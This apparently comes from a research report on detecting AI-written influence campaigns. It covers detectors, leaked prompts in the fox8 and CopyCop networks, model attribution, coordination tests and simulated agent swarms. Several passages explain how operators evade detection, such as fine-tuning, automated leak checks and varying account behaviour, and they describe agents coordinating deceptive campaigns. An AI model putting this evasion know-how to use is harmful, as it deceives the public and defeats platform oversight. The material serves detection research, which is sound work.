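Fine-tuning a model on one author's work makes its text much harder to detect than showing it samples does. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had models write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of award-winning authors. Detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from instructions and examples alone. When the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, detectors flagged only 3% of its excerpts. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

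That experiment used literary fiction and detectors from 2025. Newer detectors might do better if their developers trained them on text from fine-tuned models. But each fine-tuned model writes differently, and developers may never see text from a model that its operator keeps private. To fine-tune a model, Megan's operators would need a large collection of suitable posts, which they could copy from real people, and less money than it costs to run forty accounts for a month.

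### Machine-written and deceptive text

Even when a detector correctly identifies machine-written text, that doesn't show whether the text is true. People tend to write differently when they are trying to deceive, so style can help to identify lies that people write themselves. But a language model writes in much the same style whether its user wants a true statement or a false one. Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, using two collections of text in which a model completed or edited news articles, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Detectors that rely on style could recognise machine text, but couldn't reliably separate the false content from the legitimate.

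In 2020, few people had a language model at hand when they wrote, so machine authorship was itself a reason to be suspicious of a post. That is no longer true. Huang and colleagues ran one of their detectors, which has a false positive rate of about 0.01%, on computer science papers that contain proofs. It flagged about 1% of prose passages in 2023 and 41% in August 2026. Most of these researchers presumably have nothing to hide, except in some cases that they used AI.

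Take the earlier example of 1,000 operation accounts among 1,000,000, and assume that a detector catches 97% of machine text with a false positive rate of 0.01%. If only the operation uses AI, the detector flags 970 of its accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so 91% of the flags are on the operation's accounts. If 10% of the innocent users also write their posts with a chatbot, the detector flags about 96,900 of their accounts too, and the operation's share of the flags falls to about 1%. A perfect detector would do no better, because those users did post machine text.

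Many people also use a chatbot only to polish their own draft, and detectors have trouble distinguishing the result from text that a model wrote outright. The detectors that Huang and colleagues built flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that a person had written and a model had polished. When the researchers raised the threshold until the text-based detector flagged no polished reviews, it caught no more than 0.1% of those that a model had written outright. A later version with a separate category for polished text did much better on the same reviews. Whether polished text counts as AI-written is partly a matter of definition. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues used, a text counts as AI prose even if a model changed only about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram ignores edits below a certain amount.

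Some researchers have considered more than the wording. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) compared several definitions of machine-written text and found that existing detectors did worst when the definition depended on the writer's intent or on who supplied the content. Commercial detectors did best on the other definitions but worst on these. The strongest general-purpose models can now judge content better. In the test of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified whether a person or a model had come up with the ideas 97% of the time. But Megan's client supplies the complaint about electricity prices and a model writes the post, just as when a real nurse asks a chatbot to turn her own complaint into a post. A detector that judges both the prose and the ideas correctly will therefore give the two posts the same result.

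## Leaked prompts, repeated text and traces of the model used

Megan Doyle's operators and a real nurse would give a chatbot very different instructions, even if the resulting posts look alike. Operators sometimes accidentally publish their instructions, along with refusals and other chatbot output intended for the operator rather than the reader. These leaks can prove things that style can't, but they expose only careless operators, and a simple check before publication would catch most leaks.

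### The fox8 network

Early versions of ChatGPT often refused requests with the phrase "as an AI language model". Operators who posted its output automatically also posted the refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. The phrase alone was poor evidence of a bot, since 76 accounts in a sample of 100 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

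Some of the more suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites posing as news outlets, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer selected the 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the three. These accounts followed and replied to one another, posted stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The researchers had found the candidates through the leaks, then used the shared links to separate the network from people talking about ChatGPT.

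Among the accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful or hateful, and in 12% it was explaining that it couldn't do something, such as browse Twitter. ChatGPT answered harmless requests without revealing that a model wrote the tweets, so the 81% can't be taken as the share of all the operator's requests that were hateful.

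The same selection effect applies to whole accounts and networks. All 1,140 accounts had posted the phrase, so the search would have missed any account in the same network that never did, and any network whose operator deleted refusals before posting. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "the tip of the iceberg", and Menczer later wrote, in an article that Stuff reprinted in February 2026, that its coders had been "a bit sloppy". Fox8 therefore shows that such networks existed by early 2023, but not how many there were or how well a typical one was hidden.

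The detectors of the time would not have found the fox8 botnet. Botometer rated nearly all its accounts as human. OpenAI's text classifier did better in a test with equal numbers of fox8 and human accounts. But at the best threshold from that test, it flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. When Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

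### A checklist in a French article

The most detailed leaks come from CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that spreads stories for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles that 84 of these sites published between December 2024 and December 2025 with 2,385 articles on similar topics from the mainstream French press.

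They then used an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, to mark any text in each CopyCop article that looked like a leak and to assign the article to one category.

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article doesn't mention Macron |
| An assumed identity | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
| English in a French article | 42 | "But may be que" |

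Together these 238 articles make up 9% of the collection and appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. The counts are approximate because the researchers didn't compare Qwen's answers with labels from human readers. Some of the English may not be a leak. One of their examples, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, is also standard wording on sites built with WordPress, which CopyCop often uses. Most of the assumed identities came from a single site. Articles on the other 34 sites may also be machine-written, even though they showed no leaks.

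One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with an "Instructions Checklist", the model's ten-point account of how it had carried out its instructions. By this account, it had extracted the text of an existing article, rewritten it in French and removed all mention of other media. It had also added condemnations of President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and praise for Vladimir Putin. It marked an instruction to focus on France's economic problems as not applicable because the original article didn't mention them.

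The checklist is evidence of intent, which detectors of machine text can't provide. It shows that someone ordered the article's political slant and that the article was a disguised copy of someone else's work. Measurements of style could not have shown either. Icard and colleagues found that 11% of sentences in the average CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the press, and that CopyCop's articles were more subjective and more negative. But an angry columnist might write that way too, and a model might do so without being told to.

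The checklist is still only the model's account of its instructions, and it garbles the target of criticism as "Macron/Mercredi" (*mercredi* is French for Wednesday). It also covers only one article, but the 115 comments on the task suggest that the operators gave similar instructions for many others. The low rate of quotation fits an instruction not to mention other media. Icard and colleagues did not test whether the rest of the articles praise Putin. The checklist also doesn't identify who gave the instructions.

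### Sentences that appear twice

The researchers also looked for sentences that CopyCop's articles shared, after removing exact duplicates. Nearly 10% of the articles had more than half their sentences in common with another article, compared with 2.5% of articles in the mainstream press.

The median CopyCop article has 14 sentences, so an overlap of more than half means at least eight identical ones. Two writers are very unlikely to produce eight identical sentences by chance, so the overlap is good evidence that the articles share a source. It is much weaker evidence that a machine wrote them, because newspapers also reprint the same agency reports. A model that reworded each article separately should produce little overlap. The repetition may come from operators who reposted finished articles with small changes.

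Repeated text is therefore most useful for connecting sites. It is also easy to avoid, because a short program can compare each new article with everything the network has already published and send the article back to the model if too many sentences match.

### Rewriting a text to find its author

Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), from the security company Recorded Future, pointed to uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, as the source of CopyCop's articles. One article included the model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. That is close to the March 2023 cutoff of the small version of Llama 3, and models often get this date slightly wrong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, had also spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama model. In a French television interview,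 he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers.

Icard and colleagues tested this conclusion using only the articles. Their method, called Raidar, asks a model to rewrite a text and measures how much it changes. Like DetectGPT, it assumes that a model's writing is already close to the wording a model would choose, so a model should change machine-written text less than human text. The score for an original text *t*₁ and its rewritten version *t*₂ is

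score = 1 − lev(*t*₁, *t*₂) / max(|*t*₁|, |*t*₂|),

where lev is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and |*t*| is the length of a text in characters. Suppose a model rewrites an article of 1,500 characters as one of 1,400, and the two versions are 600 changes apart. The score is 1 − 600/1,500, or 0.6. If a newspaper article of the same length needs 900 changes, its score is 0.4. A higher score means the model changed less.

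If Llama 3 wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than they change press articles. The researchers had seven models rewrite every article using seven different prompts. Three were the Llama 3 versions that Insikt Group suspected, and the other four were for comparison.

| Rewriting model | Result |
|---|---|
| Three versions of Llama 3 | Changed CopyCop's articles less |
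| Mistral | Changed CopyCop's articles less, with the largest gap of all |
| Zephyr, based on Mistral | Changed CopyCop's articles less |
| Qwen2 | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | Changed CopyCop's articles more |

Icard and colleagues conclude that the result supports the attribution to Llama 3 and suggests that the operators may have used Mistral models too. The support is weak, because two of the four comparison models behaved just like the suspected models and the clearest result came from a model nobody had suspected. The operators may have used Mistral, or Llama and Mistral models may simply rewrite text in similar ways. The press articles could also have been easier to change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their length. Whether an article came from CopyCop or the press explained only about 2% of the variation between articles.

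A clearer test would have each candidate model write some French articles, and then check whether rewriting could identify which model wrote each one. This would still cover only the candidate models, and the method is slow, taking an average of 95.5 hours per model to rewrite both collections on a powerful graphics processor. Insikt Group's case for Llama 3 is more convincing because it rests on a leaked reply, Dougan's remarks and a filmed script, none of which depends on style.

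### Other ways to name the model

Other researchers have had more success, mostly with longer lists of known examples. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers from eight models, each from a different family, such as Claude, GPT and Llama. It identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every answer, removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation, and cut words from the beginning and end. Accuracy fell to 56%, still far above chance. Models within one family were much harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

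*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) reports almost perfect results for four commercial model families, but in a very narrow setting. Every model analysed political statements under the same instructions, and GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" in nearly all its answers. Operators give their models many different tasks, so an investigator can't count on finding a phrase repeated this consistently.

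Naming the model is generally harder than telling that a machine wrote the text. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found that human essays formed a distinct group while the essays of several older models overlapped. New versions of a model add to the difficulty, and *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) treats recognising them as a separate problem from recognising versions a classifier has already seen. Like Burrows's Delta, a classifier trained on eight models will pick one of the eight even when a ninth wrote the text.

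The strongest chatbots can now tell which developer's model wrote a text without any training examples, but only for some developers. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The chatbots usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude and Qwen3.8 models for GPT, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output and Qwen's had used GPT's.

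These errors affect the models that a careful operator is most likely to choose. Knowing that Claude wrote Megan's posts would help an investigator, because Anthropic might have a record of the requests. If Kimi K3 wrote them on the firm's own computer, no such record exists, and an investigator who trusted the chatbot's answer would ask the wrong company. Even a correct answer of "Llama 3" would do little to identify who is responsible, since anyone can download that model.

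### Whether the mistakes are becoming rarer

In November 2025, the operators of influence campaigns still looked careless. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika review of well-documented influence operations, found that AI had made them faster and larger but not better. One operation, CopyCop, left prompts in articles and even headlines, and published nearly identical headlines on several sites. A network that was probably Chinese reworded articles from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, but left the CGTN logo in some of the pictures. The source code of one of its sites contained what looked like the request for the site's "vibrant and sleek logo design".

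Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes similar slips in a pro-Russian network of more than 500 Telegram accounts, some of which accidentally posted their prompts. The accounts also replied without regard to context. When a channel posted a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch for a drug raid, they responded within minutes with 28 indignant messages, many about American policy.

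Both reports have the same selection problem as the fox8 study, because Graphika can describe only the operations that someone has caught. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reduces this problem by using trained classifiers to find pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X, whether or not they had leaked anything. Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their number of posts and began to behave less like bots. The typical pro-Russian account went from using two languages to using six. This suggests operators are taking more care, but the company did not count leaks, and its classifiers may miss the best-hidden accounts.

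Some operators still make obvious mistakes. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported in March that one group had left its full prompts in the code of more than 200 sites. This was advertising fraud rather than political influence, but the leak was the same kind. None of these sources measures the yearly number of leaks per thousand posts, so it is unclear whether operators are making fewer mistakes or just publishing more text in which to make them.

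Refusals are easy to avoid by using an uncensored model, but Insikt Group notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Some CopyCop articles contained model output about the request being unclear. Better open-weight models should reduce this problem.

Operators can also check their text before they publish it. A list of a few phrases would have stopped most of fox8's refusals, and a program that recognises languages would catch long stretches of English in a French article. For everything else, they could have a second model read each article for leaks, as Icard and colleagues did. If that check had caught 95% of the 238 articles, about 12 would have remained. An investigator might need only one of them, as the checklist shows, so a very large operation could still expose itself.

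Whether operators check for leaks depends on how much a leak would harm them. The advertising fraudsters spent less than $2.25 on each article page and needed visitors to see the adverts, not to trust the site. Megan's client is paying for people to believe in her, so her operators have more reason to check.

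## How accounts behave, singly and together

Megan Doyle's operators can check her posts for leaked instructions, but that check doesn't change when she posts, whom she answers or which links she shares. Researchers have used these patterns to identify Russian trolls, people paid to run fake accounts, without reading what they wrote. Others have found groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be unconnected. Both approaches caught many accounts from past operations, though text often identified the same accounts just as well. Language models can now help operators vary behaviour as well as wording, and in one test on real Telegram data, campaigns that did so evaded the usual coordination detectors.

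### Actions and reactions

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, tried to identify the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts from their activity around the 2016 American election. They compared 342 of the agency's accounts with 1,981 ordinary users. At each step an account could tweet, retweet, reply to or mention someone, or stay silent. Other people could retweet it, reply to or mention it, or ignore it. This gives 12 combinations of action and reaction. The researchers dropped the one in which nothing happens and represented each account's history as a long sequence of the other 11.

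They cut the sequences into windows of 50 to 200 symbols and trained a neural network to label each window as a troll's or an ordinary user's. An account's Troll Score is the share of its windows that the network labels as a troll's. If the network labels 160 of Megan's 200 windows as a troll's, her score is 0.8, and the detector flags her if that is above its threshold.

The AUROC was about 0.99 for windows and 0.91 for whole accounts. Busy accounts supply more windows, so the higher figure may mostly reflect performance on those accounts. About 95% of ordinary users scored 0.02 or less, and 80% of the trolls scored at least 0.8. But one troll in ten scored 0.5 or less and looked much like an ordinary user.

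Without the reactions, using only what accounts did, the network's AUROC fell to about 0.82 and it detected almost none of the trolls' windows. Most trolls kept tweeting and retweeting regardless of the response they got, while ordinary users joined more discussions. This fits with the trolls having messages to deliver whether or not anyone answered.

Two older methods that read the tweets did even better, with AUROCs above 0.99. Ezzeddine and colleagues then tested the methods on accounts from several countries' operations during the 2020 election, most of them linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda. The behavioural method fell to about 0.80, while the text methods reached 0.97 and 0.98. The researchers think the text methods probably did so well on the Russian trolls because of their mistakes in English, and expect the behavioural method to hold up better once language models correct such mistakes.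 That prediction is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because people wrote both sets of tweets before ChatGPT existed.

### Ninety-nine trolls on Reddit

A later study, *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026), found a small advantage for behaviour. It used the histories of 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. It summarised each user as a table of how often they took each of six actions in each of 12 situations. For example, after a reply that disagrees with them, a user might wait 60% of the time, answer 30% and start a new thread 10%. In the most accurate version, one program learned to imitate a user's choices while a second tried to tell the imitation from the real history. A classifier then compared the resulting tables.

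The researchers measured success with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught, and macro-F1 averages the scores for trolls and ordinary users. The median was 94.9% for behaviour and 91.2% for text. Each test group had only about 66 accounts, so the 3.7-point gap amounts to two or three accounts. The behavioural tables also weren't completely independent of wording, since a program had used the text of the replies to label them as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing.

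Behaviour had a much larger advantage over text when the classifier saw only an account's first three actions, scoring 91.4% against 74.2%. Trolls often opened with several new threads in quick succession, while new users more often began by replying to someone. Detecting trolls this early could help a platform stop an operation before it finds an audience.

Half the accounts in these tests belonged to trolls. If only one account in 1,000 did, and a detector caught 95% of troll accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 2% of the accounts it flagged would belong to trolls.

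The accounts that escaped detection suggest how other operators could evade it. Of the 99 accounts, 81 mainly started threads or commented directly on posts, and hardly ever replied to other comments. The other 18 behaved more like ordinary users. The classifiers consistently missed three accounts that mostly talked with other users, including one that spent 77.5% of its actions on replies. These three may have been cover accounts, or ordinary users Reddit had wrongly accused.

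A human employee needs more time to hold a conversation than to write another post, which may be why so few of the trolls conversed. A language model can write a relevant reply in seconds, and the agent in the MEK case held live conversations. A classifier trained on Internet Research Agency accounts may therefore rely on how rarely they conversed, a habit that AI-run accounts don't need to have.

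Buying or stealing real accounts also helps operators avoid detection. Schneider and colleagues simulated accounts that an ordinary user had run before a troll took over. When half of the history came from the ordinary user, behaviour-based and text-based detection both scored 86% to 87%, but the behaviour-based results varied much more.

### Political language without the mistakes

If a language model corrects an operator's English, a detector can still look at the subject and tone of the posts. Feehan (2026), in *Framing Influence*, tested whether moral, emotional and partisan language could separate the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts from Americans'. The classifier's accuracy of 77% to 78% measures only how well it sorted American accounts into politicians, politically engaged users and randomly chosen users. When Feehan gave it the Russian accounts, it classed 55% as random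 users and 43% as engaged ones.

Feehan then turned the model's output into a score for how political an account seemed. Thresholds low enough to catch 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts also flagged nearly all the politicians and engaged users, and more than 70% of ordinary users. Even if Russians ran 1% of all accounts, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be Russian.

This was a harder test than the one Ezzeddine and colleagues gave their text methods, because those methods were trained on known trolls' tweets, while Feehan's model was trained only on how different kinds of Americans sound. Still, the result shows how closely the agency's political language resembled that of the people it was imitating, and correcting the grammar would only increase the resemblance.

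### Accounts that change their behaviour

An account that changes hands may suddenly start to behave differently. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) measures such changes by writing each account's history as a string of characters, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. One version cuts the string wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour, then measures how much each session differs from the one before.

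One of their measures uses file compression, which shortens a string by finding repetition in it. If *C*(*s*) is the compressed length of a session *s*, the distance between two sessions is

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = (*C*(*s*₁*s*₂) − min(*C*(*s*₁), *C*(*s*₂))) / max(*C*(*s*₁), *C*(*s*₂)),

where *s*₁*s*₂ is the two sessions joined together. Suppose one session compresses to 40 bytes, another to 50, and the two together to 60. The distance is (60 − 40)/50, or 0.4. Two nearly identical sessions take up little more space together than one does alone, so their distance is close to 0.

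The researchers did the same for what the posts contained, such as links, hashtags and pictures. They counted how many of an account's distances fell into each of ten ranges, which gave 20 numbers per account. A classifier then compared these with the numbers for labelled accounts.

Real people varied their behaviour moderately. Some bots hardly varied, while others changed drastically, perhaps because someone had given them a new purpose. The Internet Research Agency account that posed as Tennessee's Republican Party switched suddenly between natural-looking and repetitive activity. In a test on tens of thousands of bots and people, the method had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a later version of Botometer, which uses more than 1,000 features.

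Accounts from the same campaign changed in similar ways, but the pattern differed between campaigns. The classifier averaged an F1 score of 0.88 across 32 state-linked campaigns on Twitter, with equal numbers of campaign and control accounts. But its training data included other accounts from the campaign being tested. An investigator who has found part of a network could use the method to look for the rest, but the test doesn't show whether it would find an unknown network. An operator could also copy the sequence of actions from a real person's account and use a language model to write the text.

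### Office hours

Schneider and colleagues also found that the Reddit trolls were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, early morning in the United States. The researchers interpret this as an effort to influence the day's discussions from the start, but it was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so the agency's office hours may explain the peak just as well. The trolls were about twice as likely as ordinary users to act again within a minute (25.2% against 12.8%), and more than three times as likely to go silent for over 72 hours (4.4% against 1.3%).

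Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, had an even clearer routine. In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to the operation and linked them to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The operators worked from different parts of China but seemed to get their content and internet access from a central source. Groups of accounts posted in shifts, with bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, and breaks for lunch and supper.

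An analyst can hardly see a lunch break in the history of one account that posts three times a day. The break becomes visible when the analyst combines posts from a group of accounts, but the analyst must first know which accounts belong together. Operators can also easily remove the pattern by scheduling posts, and an AI agent doesn't stop for lunch, though it may have timing habits of its own.

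### Finding accounts that act together

Coordination detectors look for accounts that have too many unusual things in common. The analyst first lists each account's links, reposts, images or hashtags, or the short periods in which it was active.

Suppose an analyst collects 10,000 accounts that discuss electricity prices. Among them are Megan, another of the firm's inventions called Kyle, and Rosa, a real nurse. Each has shared two of the following three items:

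| Item | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Megan | Kyle | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper story | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Television news clip | 1,000 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Article on the firm's fake news site | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair has exactly one item in common, so simply counting shared items can't distinguish them. The analyst therefore gives rare items more weight. If *N* is the number of accounts and *nᵢ* the number that shared item *i*, the item's weight is

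*wᵢ* = log₁₀(*N*/*nᵢ*).

This gives the newspaper story and the television clip a weight of 1 each, and the article on the fake news site a weight of 3. An account's value *aᵢ* for an item is the weight multiplied by the number of times the account shared it, or 0 if it never did. The analyst then calculates the cosine similarity of two accounts *a* and *b*:

sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

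The result is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they have the same items in the same proportions. Megan's values are 1, 0 and 3, Kyle's are 0, 1 and 3, and Rosa's are 1, 1 and 0. The similarity between Megan and Kyle is 9/10, or 0.9. Rosa's similarity to each of them is 1/(√10 × √2), or about 0.22. Without the weights, all three pairs would have scored 0.5.

We next need to know how often strangers would look this similar. Suppose two strangers share the same article during the same eight-hour day, each at an independently chosen moment. They will share it within two minutes of each other about once in 120 times. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If every pair had three articles in common, about 29 innocent pairs would match within two minutes on all three. With five articles, the expected number is only 0.002, so five matches between Megan and Kyle would be strong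 evidence.

But real users don't post independently of one another, because they follow the same sources, receive the same notifications and react to the same events. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. About a tenth of the forwarded posts appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. Two channels that follow the same source could easily forward the same posts almost simultaneously without any contact. Analysts therefore need to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary users who discuss the same subjects, or shuffle the data many times to see how much similarity would arise by chance.

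Finally, the analyst draws a line between every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and looks for densely connected groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst connects Megan to Kyle and leaves Rosa out. If thirty of the firm's accounts keep sharing the same rare articles, nearly all of them will be connected to one another.

### What coordination tests catch

In *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, Ferrara (2026) found that coordination was still a strong signal in seven state campaigns on Twitter, which together included about 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts. In the five campaigns for which Ferrara had a matched group of ordinary users, the campaign accounts coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than those users, even though the accounts' language no longer resembled that of the 2016 trolls. The analysis showed the same pattern when repeated on operations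 from twelve more countries or groups of countries.

This is good evidence that coordination outlasted the older language tells in the operations Ferrara studied. However, the archives contain only campaigns that someone caught, possibly because their accounts were coordinated.

Individual coordination tests are also much less reliable than the general pattern suggests. Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their own method with three of them on the 32 Twitter campaigns and on fox8, the botnet that accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals:

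| Method | Average F1, 32 campaigns | F1, fox8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same posts | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Behavioural change | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The repost test scored at least 0.95 on four of the 32 campaigns and zero on nine. It works when an operation's accounts repost the same things, and finds nothing when they use another tactic. An investigator therefore has to try several tests, and each extra test raises the chance of a false match.

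ChatGPT's fluent text didn't protect fox8, a careless botnet, from simple coordination tests. The comparison with human accounts was probably easy, though, because those accounts came from four older, unrelated datasets and had little reason to repost the same things as fox8 or to post at the same times.

### Fans, activists and states that only seem to cooperate

Coordination tests also flag real people who organise, such as a singer's fans who post the same hashtag at midnight or a nurses' union whose members share the same article about electricity bills. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users can also come to behave alike without any explicit coordination.

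Accounts run by two governments may repost the same popular tweet about a war for the same reason everyone else does. Without ordinary users for comparison, researchers have mistaken this kind of overlap for cooperation between states. A 2023 study claimed to have found "intentional, strategic interaction" among the influence operations of thirteen states, including cooperation between Russia and Iran and between Cuba and Venezuela, according to USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025). *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) tested the claim again with more kinds of behaviour and a control group of ordinary users, and found no evidence that the states had coordinated.

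When Antonakaki and Ioannidis searched for channels whose messages had similar meanings, they found that false positives fell unevenly across political perspectives. A platform that suspended accounts on this evidence alone could silence one side of a conflict more than the other, even if it applied the same threshold to everyone.

### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that AI will make coordination much harder to see. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once.

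Coordination tests rely on accounts behaving too similarly to be independent. A swarm can avoid this by giving each account its own slang, interests and posting rhythm. The researchers expect that attackers will eventually train swarms to reproduce the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. In the example with three accounts, if Kyle shared a different article from the fake news site a day later, his similarity to Megan would drop from 0.9 to zero. Megan would then score as more similar to Rosa than to her colleague Kyle.

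Megan and the other accounts still have to complain about electricity prices, however the model words each post. Schroeder and colleagues include shared objectives in their definition of a swarm, and recommend that platforms look for accounts whose narratives are converging. They don't expect any detector to be foolproof, and say detection should mainly aim to make attacks more expensive and complicated.

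Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested both sides of this argument by adding campaigns written by a language model to their real Telegram data, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to the campaigns. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or stopped using links. A detector that compared the meaning of messages could still find campaigns that pushed their message loudly, even in more than one language, but it missed the quiet ones.

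The swarm argument is right about the older tests, but a detector based on meaning can still find campaigns that repeat their message often. That result comes from 195 channels that published in English and Russian during a war. Many of them covered the same events, which makes a campaign harder to detect by meaning. A campaign on a subject that few people discuss might be easier to find.

### Simulated campaigns

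Other researchers have let AI agents run entire campaigns on simulated platforms. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten campaign agents among 40 that played ordinary users, and asked the ten to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to propose strategies, which another agent combined into a plan.

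Nobody told the agents how to coordinate. As they got more information and organisation, they interacted more densely with one another, wrote more similar posts and reposted the same content more often. Knowing who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as holding regular meetings. An operator who gives agents a goal and a list of allies may therefore unintentionally create a network that ordinary tests can find. The agents also had no instructions to hide their connections, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could have hidden them.

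In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated far larger campaigns. Their main experiments had 10,000 simulated members of the public and 1,000 agents working for the campaign. A manager agent watched progress and sent the other campaign agents private guidance, but never posted. The campaigns went through ten phases, from studying the audience to adapting the message and evaluating the results.

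The researchers ran each simulation with and without the campaign and compared how the public's opinions changed on a scale from 0 to 10. The campaigns raised simulated trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These figures are weak evidence of persuasion in the real world, because a language model rated each post's persuasiveness and a formula converted that rating into a change of opinion.

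*IO Factory* is also weak evidence about detection, which it didn't test. It reports a "coordinated posting score" of 1.000 for the campaigns in both main experiments, but doesn't define the score or compare it with one for ordinary users. One account in eleven belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than on a real platform. Several of its authors also wrote the *Science* article, so the paper isn't an independent test of that article's argument.

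In both simulations, language models also played the ordinary users, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that this can make results misleading. Besides adding campaigns to real data, they built a simulated copy of their Telegram channels in which a language model wrote the posts. The simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, and every detector failed because everyone in the simulation sounded the same. A detector that fails in such a simulation may still work when the ordinary users are real people.

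### What a hidden campaign would have to give up

None of these studies had account data from a real campaign run entirely by AI agents. Fox8 comes closest, but it dates from 2022 and 2023. Agents have since run accounts for Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns. Without a labelled collection of those accounts and comparable ordinary ones, nobody can measure how many of the agents' accounts a coordination test would have found. X and Reddit have also made such data harder for outside researchers to collect.

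Past operations may have been easier to catch because they made little effort to adapt. Ferrara re-tested five common beliefs about them: that they are unified armies, succeed through moral and emotional language, make their own content go viral, learn from the response to their posts, and have become indistinguishable from ordinary users. The evidence weakened or contradicted all five. Most of the behaviour was scripted, and there was little sign that operators learned from what worked. Ferrara warns that an adversary who used language models to learn from feedback would look measurably different from these campaigns.

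Ferrara's results also suggest that operators could give up some coordination without losing much reach. The campaigns' own accounts supplied only 0.1% to 5.3% of the reach of their most successful posts, and accounts outside the known operation supplied the rest. If real people ran those outside accounts, the operators would have lost little by having their own accounts stop reposting one another. But some of the outside accounts may have been undetected fakes, and Ferrara's data can't rule this out.

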